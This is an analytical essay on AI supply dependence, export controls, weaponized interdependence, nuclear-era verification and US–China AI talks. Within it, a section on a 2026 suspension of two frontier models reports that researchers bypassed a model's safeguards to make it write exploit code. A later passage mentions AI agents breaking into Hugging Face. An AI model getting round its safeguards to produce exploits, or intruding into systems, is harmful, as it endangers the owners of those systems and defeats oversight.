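Suppose a country accepts the use of 10,000 hosted chips on the terms just described. Within a few years its clinics, banks and tax office depend on the chips, and the supplier can threaten to cut off access. The country is better off than before, but its government may hesitate to vote against the supplier at the United Nations. People have argued for more than a century about whether such ties prevent wars or only give one side a way to threaten the other.

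### Whether commerce keeps the peace

The journalist Norman Angell made the best-known argument that commerce makes war unprofitable in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, so an army that seized a rival's capital city would ruin its own country's banks and customers too. Angell claimed only that nobody could profit from war, but many readers took him to mean that war would not happen. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914.

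The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested the idea on many pairs of states, first for 1950 to 1985 and later back to the 1880s. They estimated each pair's yearly chance of a militarised dispute, meaning anything from a threat of force to a war. They measured dependence as the trade between the two states divided by national output, and used the less dependent state's figure because that state has less to lose by fighting. The risk was roughly 40% lower when that figure was one standard deviation higher. A yearly risk of 3%, for example, would fall to 1.8%, and the chance of at least one dispute in 20 years would fall from 46% to 30%.

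Other scholars reached different answers, often from much the same data.

| Study | Period | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine Barbieri, 1996 | 1870–1938 | Measures each partner's share of a state's total trade | Heavy dependence went with more disputes |
| Omar Keshk and colleagues, 2004 | Since 1950 | Estimates the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together | Disputes reduce trade, but trade does not reduce disputes |
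| Erik Gartzke, 2007 | Since 1950 | Adds financial openness, development and shared interests | Open capital markets reduce disputes; trade has no clear effect |
| Philippe Martin and colleagues, 2008 | Since 1950 | Separates trade within a pair from trade with everyone else | Trade within the pair lowers the risk of war; trade with others raises it |
| Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010 | Since 1950 | Estimates both effects together, allowing for size and distance in each | Trade reduces disputes |

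Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. A country with an output of $100 billion might trade $5 billion in all, $4 billion of it with one neighbour. By Barbieri's measure it depends heavily on that neighbour (80%), but by Oneal and Russett's it hardly does (4%). Gartzke's result has a separate explanation, which fits Fearon's point about private information. A government that needs foreign investors can show its resolve without fighting by making a threat that drives them away.

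Trade probably lowers the risk of war somewhat. But the effect disappears under some reasonable changes of method, and researchers can't settle the question with an experiment because they can't assign trade to countries at random.

Dale Copeland argued in 1996 that heavy trade goes with peace in some years and war in others because leaders care about the trade they expect in the future, whatever its present level. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when Washington froze Japanese assets and in effect stopped the oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The quarrel had already begun, since Washington was responding to Japan's conquests, but the embargo gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight before their fuel ran out.

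A small calculation shows how expectations affect a country that imports AI. Suppose the service is worth $4 billion a year, but losing it would cost $10 billion, because the country has let go of the staff and systems that did the work before. If *p* is the chance that supply continues, depending on the service pays only when

4*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 71%. A fallback that cut the loss to $2 billion would lower that limit to 33%. A country with a good fallback can therefore accept a supplier that it only half trusts.

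Sharing AI gives the supplier little reason for restraint. If a country with Kenya's output, about $130 billion, spent 2% of it on American AI, that spending would equal less than 0.01% of American output. By Oneal and Russett's measure, this would hardly make the two economies interdependent.

### What the holder of a hub can do

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how states can use such lopsided ties as weapons, and called this "weaponized interdependence". Their argument starts from the shape of networks. If ten banks all deal directly with one another, they have 45 links, and a government that cuts one leaves 44. If all ten instead send their messages through one hub, whoever controls the hub can read all of them, or isolate any bank with a single order.

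Governments have used both powers on SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury began obtaining SWIFT's data after the September 11 attacks to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions. In each case, a government needed a hub that few users could avoid and laws that let it give orders to the hub's owner.

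The United States has both for AI, since it holds most of the world's AI compute and its companies make the leading closed models. Hosted access gives it unusually fine control, because a provider knows each customer and handles the text of every request. But each time a country uses a hub to pressure others, it gives them a reason to leave, and its threats lose their force once they have left.

### Satellite navigation

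The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a useful comparison because a military power shared it with everyone for free. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the Reagan administration announced that civilians everywhere could use GPS, which the US military was still building.

The Pentagon deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal to keep enemies from using it to aim missiles. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, which was good enough for a ship at sea but not for a car in a city. President Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. In 2007 the government said that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add these errors.

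Europe still built its own system, Galileo. It approved the project in 2002, over American objections, and began offering services in 2016, after spending about €10 billion. China completed its BeiDou system in 2020. Both feared losing GPS, but they also wanted work for their own space industries. The United States had treated civilian users well since 2000, but that was not enough to reassure governments that worried about what it could do in a war.

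Users have benefited from having both GPS and Galileo. The United States and the European Union agreed in 2004 to make the two systems' signals compatible, and an ordinary phone now combines several satellite navigation systems, so losing one would hardly affect its user.

AI gives its owner more power than GPS does. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so the United States cannot see who is using GPS and would struggle to deny it to one customer without jamming a whole region. However, Europe took 14 years from approval to first service to build an alternative to GPS, while a country that loses a hosted AI model can switch to an open-weight one much sooner if it has the chips to run it.

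### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that used it to find flaws in their own software. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that there were about 150 such organisations in more than 15 countries, including energy, water and health services.

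On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

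Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no details. A US official confirmed the order to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The likely reason emerged over the following weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

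Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight of the other models the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could still get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, however, and *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) points out that the company had itself warned that Fable "could be misused to cause serious damage" without safeguards. Anthropic's broader objection is more persuasive. Every company's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so recalling every model that has one would stop nearly all releases.

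Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. A federal judge found that the blacklisting appeared designed to punish the company, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. However, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, which suggests that officials were concerned about new models more broadly.

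The government restored access in stages:

- On 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees.
- On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide.

When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for foreign partners. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming requests more often.

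Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter to Anthropic. The company agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. It also promised the government early access to future models. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. These are sensible precautions against hackers, but they also bring the arrangement closer to the surveillance Farrell and Newman describe, since a company that reports to Washington keeps a foreign ministry's requests for a month.

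Fable was unavailable for about 18 days. Cloud companies commonly promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. The suspension lasted nearly 50 times that long. It was a nuisance for most users, because older models still worked, but it was worse for a water company still repairing flaws that Mythos had found.

The legal basis is also unsettled. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls regulate goods and information that cross a border, but Anthropic's model stayed on the company's computers while customers sent in questions. Until Congress or a court decides what counts as an export, a foreign customer cannot know which services an order might cover.

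### How allied governments responded

The European Commission responded within two days that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also called for Europe to depend less on foreign technology.

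The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron told them that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised the same worry. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be open to all countries but said that Europe also had to catch up. The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the best American models. They ended the summit without an agreement, and Clubic reports that Washington also rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

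In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd said the British government wanted to build technologies "that no one else can do without". A supplier that cut Britain off could then expect to lose access to technology it needed.

The US government is not known to have demanded anything from a foreign government in June, so the suspension was probably not coercion. But it showed every ally how quickly they could lose a service, and that American institutions would get it back first. By Copeland's reasoning, this makes allies value future supply less, whatever the US government intended.

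### Controls on chips

Chips are the older choke point. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published limits on exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration scrapped them in May. It had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then allowed them again in the summer, and in December it offered to allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

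In November 2026, Washington tightened some chip controls while approving large sales elsewhere. The Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Trump ordered a crackdown on smuggling for the third time, reportedly against Lutnick's wishes, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The government also agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

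Qatar was also one of nine countries that signed a declaration with the United States on 15 November to protect AI supply chains. The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative against "coercive dependencies", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such dependencies let suppliers put pressure on the countries that rely on them. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join. China replied that nobody should form exclusive groups in AI. The arrangement may make its members less dependent on China, but neither VOA nor Tseng reports any American promise to keep supplying the other signatories.

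Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's AI compute. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Controls also let the United States attach safety conditions to chip sales, which O'Keefe's Chips for Peace depends on.

Critics answer that smuggling undermines the controls and that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but it has lost customers whose money now pays for research at its rivals. China has also retaliated through a choke point of its own, restricting exports of the rare earths needed for electronics and weapons. In November 2026, Washington was still pressing Beijing to sell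 more.

The chip controls have given the United States time but shortened its hold on the market. The frequent changes have probably done more damage than the limits themselves. Chinese planners can adapt to a fixed limit, but after seeing the rules reversed twice in a year, they will prepare for a complete cut-off, and so will planners in friendly countries. A narrow limit on the most powerful chips, kept unchanged for several years, would do less to lower everyone's expectations of future trade.

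### Ways to make supply dependable

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do after June. Gitta Kutyniok wanted an "Airbus moment", in which governments jointly invest in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable and should secure access through contracts, backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping pointed out that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity.

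Röttger is probably right about the newest models. OpenAI is still losing a lot of money, and a European rival would have to match its spending for years before catching up. But self-reliance can also mean being able to keep essential services running, which is much cheaper.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Where it is credible | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Staff time to keep systems interchangeable | Failure or price rise at one company | An order that covers all American companies |
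| National compute | About $400 million for 10,000 chips, plus 15 megawatts of power | Loss of foreign hosting, for several years | When the chips wear out and nobody will replace them |
| Open-weight fallback | Almost nothing for the model; compute to run it | Sudden loss of a hosted model | If developers stop publishing good models |
| Treaty guarantee of supply | Little money, but concessions in return | Commercial disputes and minor quarrels | When the supplier invokes national security |
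| Copy held by a third party | Chips to run it and guards against theft | A cut-off by the supplier's government | If the holder gives in to pressure, or the copy is out of date |

Having several AI suppliers gives a country little extra protection if one government order can stop them all. Suppose that in a given year there is an 8% chance that Washington restricts every American model, and a 2% chance that any one company fails independently. A country with one American supplier has a 9.8% chance of losing service. Adding a second American supplier lowers the chance of losing both only to about 8%. If the second supplier is instead in another country and has the same 9.8% risk from unrelated causes, the chance of losing both is about 1%.

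National compute protects a country from losing hosted services, but the country still has to buy the chips from someone. Chips last about five years, so a country cut off from new ones would feel the effects slowly and have time to negotiate. It would lose that time if the chips had a remote off switch. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about this in 2025, and Nvidia denied that its chips have such a switch.

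Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is the least expensive way for a country to protect itself against losing access to shared AI. Matthias Hein, another of the researchers in The Decoder, warned against counting on companies to keep publishing such models. If they stopped, a country that had stored every good release would still have a usable model, though that model would fall further behind newer ones each year.

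A government can promise supply in a treaty, but trade agreements normally let it break its promises for national security, the reason Washington gave in June. The supplier could make the promise more believable by depositing money with a neutral bank, which would pay the customer after any cut-off of more than a week. A $500 million deposit would not stop a government that feared an attack, but it might lead officials to try a filter before a ban.

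A third party could also hold a copy of the model and run it for customers who lost access. Nuclear energy has a precedent in the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. Donors gave about $150 million to set it up. A member that loses its supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve if inspectors have found no diversion of its nuclear material.

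Unlike stored uranium, a stored AI model goes out of date. At the recent pace of progress, a year-old copy would have an eighth of the newest model's time horizon, so the supplier would have to update the reserve regularly and could stop during a dispute. The holder would also become a target for thieves. And the US government would have to license the export of the model's weights, a far bigger concession than allowing hosted access. Such a reserve looks feasible for narrow medical or defensive tools, but unlikely for frontier models.

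Every remedy on this list makes a cut-off less painful but, if Martin and colleagues are right, also makes a quarrel with the supplier less damaging, which is a reason not to aim for complete independence. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid on a fallback and buys everything else from abroad is hard to blackmail but still has plenty to lose from a conflict. For most countries, that means two suppliers under different governments and a stored open model on a modest number of national chips. Each country should switch to its fallback for a day each year to check that it works.

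### When dependence turns into coercion

A supplier may have good reasons to withdraw a dangerous service, so a cut-off alone is weak evidence of coercion. The supplier's conditions for restoring the service are better evidence. If it requires only a software repair, it is probably worried about safety, but if it requires the customer's government to change its vote, tariffs or foreign policy, it is using coercion.

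There are usually earlier signs. One is a demand for exclusivity, which leaves customers with no other source if the supplier later threatens them. American concern about partners with links to China could grow into such a demand, although it can also be an honest precaution against theft. Another sign is a change from open sale to case-by-case approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in June that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". The Qatari chip deal was also approved individually, and its renewal could become a reward for good behaviour.

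Governments should also watch for shorter licences, because each renewal is another chance to make demands. They should ask what happens to the records of their requests. Sharing evidence of hacking with Washington protects everyone, but if a trade negotiator found that the other side knew what was in her government's drafts, she would have reason to move them to a computer in her own country.

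## Agreeing on limits that rival powers can check

A stored open model can protect a hospital from its foreign supplier, but it doesn't slow a race between the United States and China. To slow that race, the two governments would have to agree on limits, and each would need a way to know whether the other was keeping them. Arms-control experts call this verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as checking whether a claim is true. The great powers first tried to agree on verification for nuclear weapons in 1946.

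### The plans of 1946

Only the United States had atomic bombs then, about nine by the middle of the year. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on international control of the technology. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity company, advised the committee. The consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

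Their report, published in March 1946, rejected the obvious plan, in which each country would run its own nuclear plants and admit inspectors. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have had to guess a government's intentions. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work.

They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium mines, run every plant able to make bomb material and do the most advanced research itself. Countries could still run small research reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine, under licence. Cheating would then be easy to recognise, because any uranium mine run by a government would break the rules, whatever the government said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so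 that if one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have plants too.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, which no state could escape by using its Security Council veto. Acheson thought this was a mistake because punishing a great power meant war, whatever the voting rules were. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a different plan.

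| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | Each state |
| What happens to cheats | Other states take it as a warning and respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In stages, as controls grow | Once controls are working | Within three months of a ban taking effect |

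The two governments disagreed mainly about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first, they could not know whether the Soviet Union was building its own. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs and might later find a reason never to give them up. Neither government could bind itself to keep its side of the bargain after the other had done so.

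The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the main American proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent. In June 1947, the Soviet Union offered regular inspection of declared plants, which the United States considered too weak to find hidden ones. Iraq's secret programme later showed that the objection was fair. The commission reported in 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year.

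There is a strong case that no version of the plan could have passed, though some historians blame Baruch's additions for the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of that programme, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Congress was also very unlikely to give up the American monopoly in return for a Soviet promise. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded that neither country was ready to take the risks the other required. Stalin was already unwilling to agree, though Baruch probably made it easier for him to refuse.

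Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from this episode for AI and other powerful technologies in a 2021 study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. They found that radical plans for international control can win wide support when people see a technology as a threat to their existence. But that support can be shallow, or cynical, as when a government backs a plan because it expects the other side to refuse it. Public opinion can push governments toward cooperation, but it is often badly informed and easy to manipulate. Scientists mattered a great deal in 1946, but most needed more political skill than they had.

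Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy probably did harm. Few people outside the bomb project knew enough to judge proposals for controlling the bomb, and those inside could be badly wrong about the other side. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. An American official who is sure that China is years behind in AI could make the same mistake, and would see no reason to bargain until the lead was gone.

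### The inspection dilemma

States rarely agree to limit their arms, although arms races waste money much as wars do. In a 2020 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring is the main obstacle. It has to reveal enough to reassure the other side, but that much information may also help the other side attack. They found this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

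In Iraq, the same security services guarded Saddam Hussein and his weapons secrets, so inspectors who learned how the services hid documents also learned how they protected him. Soon after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. A government that knows this history will worry about who else sees what inspectors learn.

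A small example shows how the dilemma can rule out a deal. Suppose a state has 20 large data centres and could hide a forbidden project in one of them. The project is worth 30 if nobody finds it, and being caught costs 20. If inspectors visit a share *x* of the sites, chosen at random, cheating does not pay when

30(1 − *x*) < 20*x*,

which means that *x* must be above 60%, or more than 12 sites. But suppose the state also believes that a rival who knew the layout of more than eight sites could cripple its AI in a single attack. It will admit inspectors to eight at most, and no number of visits satisfies both sides. Spreading the visits over several years does not help, because the state's exposure grows as fast as the inspectors' chance of finding the project.

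If the penalty for being caught were raised above 45, eight visits would be enough. Baruch's insistence on punishment therefore makes more sense, though the penalty has to be one that other states would actually impose on a great power. Alternatively, inspectors could learn less about each site on each visit. An inspector who sees only whether a machine is running a permitted program learns little that would help a bomber or a thief.

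The superpowers avoided much of the problem in 1972 by limiting things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. They didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. Later treaties let inspectors in, and the last one, New START, allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Before the visits stopped, Moscow and Washington had spent decades learning how to let each other count warheads without revealing their design. The United States and China have no such experience with each other.

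AI also leaves little time to catch cheating. If abilities double every four months and only one side stops, the other is 19% ahead after one month, 2.8 times ahead after six and eight times ahead after a year. The military advantage would be smaller and slower to appear, but an inspection system that takes a year to detect a violation would still be too slow to reassure either side.

### Ways to check limits on AI

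*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) are part of a growing technical literature on how rival powers could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Most of the proposals concern chips and data centres, because these are physical and hard to make.

| Method | What it can show | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
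| Counting chips | How much computing power a country could have | Smuggled chips, and what anyone does with the rest | Companies and customs offices keep records, but there is no international register |
| Locating large data centres | Where big clusters are and roughly how much power they draw | Small or disguised sites, and the work inside | Yes, through satellite images and public records |
| Declaring and sampling training runs | Whether a declared run kept to the rules | Runs that nobody declared | Some laws require declarations; sampling is only a proposal |
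| Inspectors on site | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Undeclared sites and erased records | Routine for nuclear material, only proposed for AI treaties |
| Devices built into chips | Where a chip is and perhaps what it is doing | Older chips and any that someone has altered | Nvidia has built optional location checks; the rest is proposed |

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies make them, and harder to count once they are sold. China has perhaps the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. A count accurate to within 5% could still miss 100,000 of them, as many as xAI installed in its first large data centre in 2024. Inspectors have the same problem measuring plutonium at reprocessing plants.

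A hundred thousand such chips draw about 150 megawatts, which requires a substation and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI already maps large American data centres this way. But a government could divide the chips among ten sites of 15 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centres or small factories. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder, though engineers are getting better at it. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips in a building are being used to train a weapon or to answer customers' questions.

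Declarations tell inspectors what a data centre is supposed to be doing. The European Union already requires developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency for 100 days, the total is

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26,

about 35 times the European threshold.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such declarations. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick some chips, read the fingerprints, and repeat small parts of the declared run to see whether the results matched. If a secret run used 10,000 of a country's two million chips, checking 600 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.995^600). Few checks are needed, but the method works only if the secret run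 uses registered chips. A limit on training also doesn't cover abilities that developers add afterwards, for instance by giving a model more computing time for each answer.

Inspectors on site can compare serial numbers with the register and see how the chips are wired together. The wiring is useful evidence because a large training run needs much faster links between chips than most other work. Inspectors can also talk to staff, who may know about a project missing from the records. But a visit could also let inspectors steal a model or a chip design, so both sides would probably want the sensitive checks to run on a sealed computer that they built together and that reports only whether the work is permitted.

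A device built into a chip could report every hour instead of once a year. Location is the easiest thing to check. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 km of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. Nvidia announced optional software of this sort in December 2025.

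More ambitious designs would make a chip block forbidden work or stop running unless its licence is renewed. China has questioned Nvidia about hidden off switches, so it would not accept an American device of this kind in its data centres. A device that only reports would be easier to accept, especially if each side could take samples apart. Nobody has yet shown that such a device could withstand a government determined to tamper with it.

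*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, including devices attached to chips from outside and protection for whistleblowers, so that one might catch what another misses. Six independent layers that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6), but these layers would not be fully independent. A state that put smuggled chips in an underground site would evade the chip count, the satellites and the built-in devices at once, which might leave only a whistleblower to expose it. The paper also warns that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attack.

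For now, the United States and China could check where most large clusters are and roughly how big they are, but not what the clusters are doing. An agreement made today would have to rely on what each side can check, as the missile treaty of 1972 did.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not tried to limit AI computing. Their officials held their only formal meeting on AI under President Joe Biden in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an official dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two sides held AI talks on the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At those talks, Treasury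 Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Each government then published its own text. The seventh item in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November 2026, and promises a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) makes the same promises in nearly the same words, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But it schedules the exchange "by November 2026" and calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had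 agreed to that term, though the Chinese text does not use it.

In the Chinese text, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", a promise that may matter more in a crisis.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably be one trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such cases, then agree how serious a case must be to warrant an alert and hire technical staff to handle it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious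 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such a channel would have been useful if the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had entered a Chinese laboratory instead. But officials could not prove over the telephone that an attack was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, supports the idea but finds it unclear how one side would reassure the other. An American official might have to hand over the agents' logs within hours, and those logs could reveal how OpenAI trains its models, which is a smaller version of the inspection dilemma.

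Earlier channels between the two countries have also failed when needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow did use their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, but they had set it up just after coming close to nuclear war, so each wanted the other to answer.

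It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that there had been technical conversations but nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Bessent said the same day that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and include exchanges on how to test models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

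Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean this meeting, and on that reading the exchange took place. Neither Global Times nor The Straits Times describes a separate session of the new dialogue or the opening of the channel.

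### The understanding on military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. His words, reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain two different promises. One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

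The broader promise would cover every drone that picks its own target, while the narrower one would allow a general to approve an offensive and then let software choose the next thousand targets.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As reported by Global Times, Xi's remark about human control was about AI in general and did not mention weapons. The public evidence that China accepted the military promise is therefore Bessent's account.

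After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments' written accounts of the meeting affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions in general, or only major operations |
| Record | Written accounts by both governments | A television interview with one minister |
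| Cost of keeping the promise | Low, since neither wants a machine to decide | High, because slower decisions can lose a battle |
| Means of checking | None | None |

The 2024 promise is narrower but firmer than the 2026 one. The 2026 promise would matter more if both sides meant the same thing by it, because it covers weapons that armies already use every day. None of the five methods of checking would help much to verify either promise. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, which a soldier could change in minutes.

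Even so, an unchecked promise can have some effect. In 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye found that suspected Chinese break-ins stayed far below their earlier level afterward, although they had begun falling about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Private companies could at least detect those break-ins, but no outsider can see who approved a strike.

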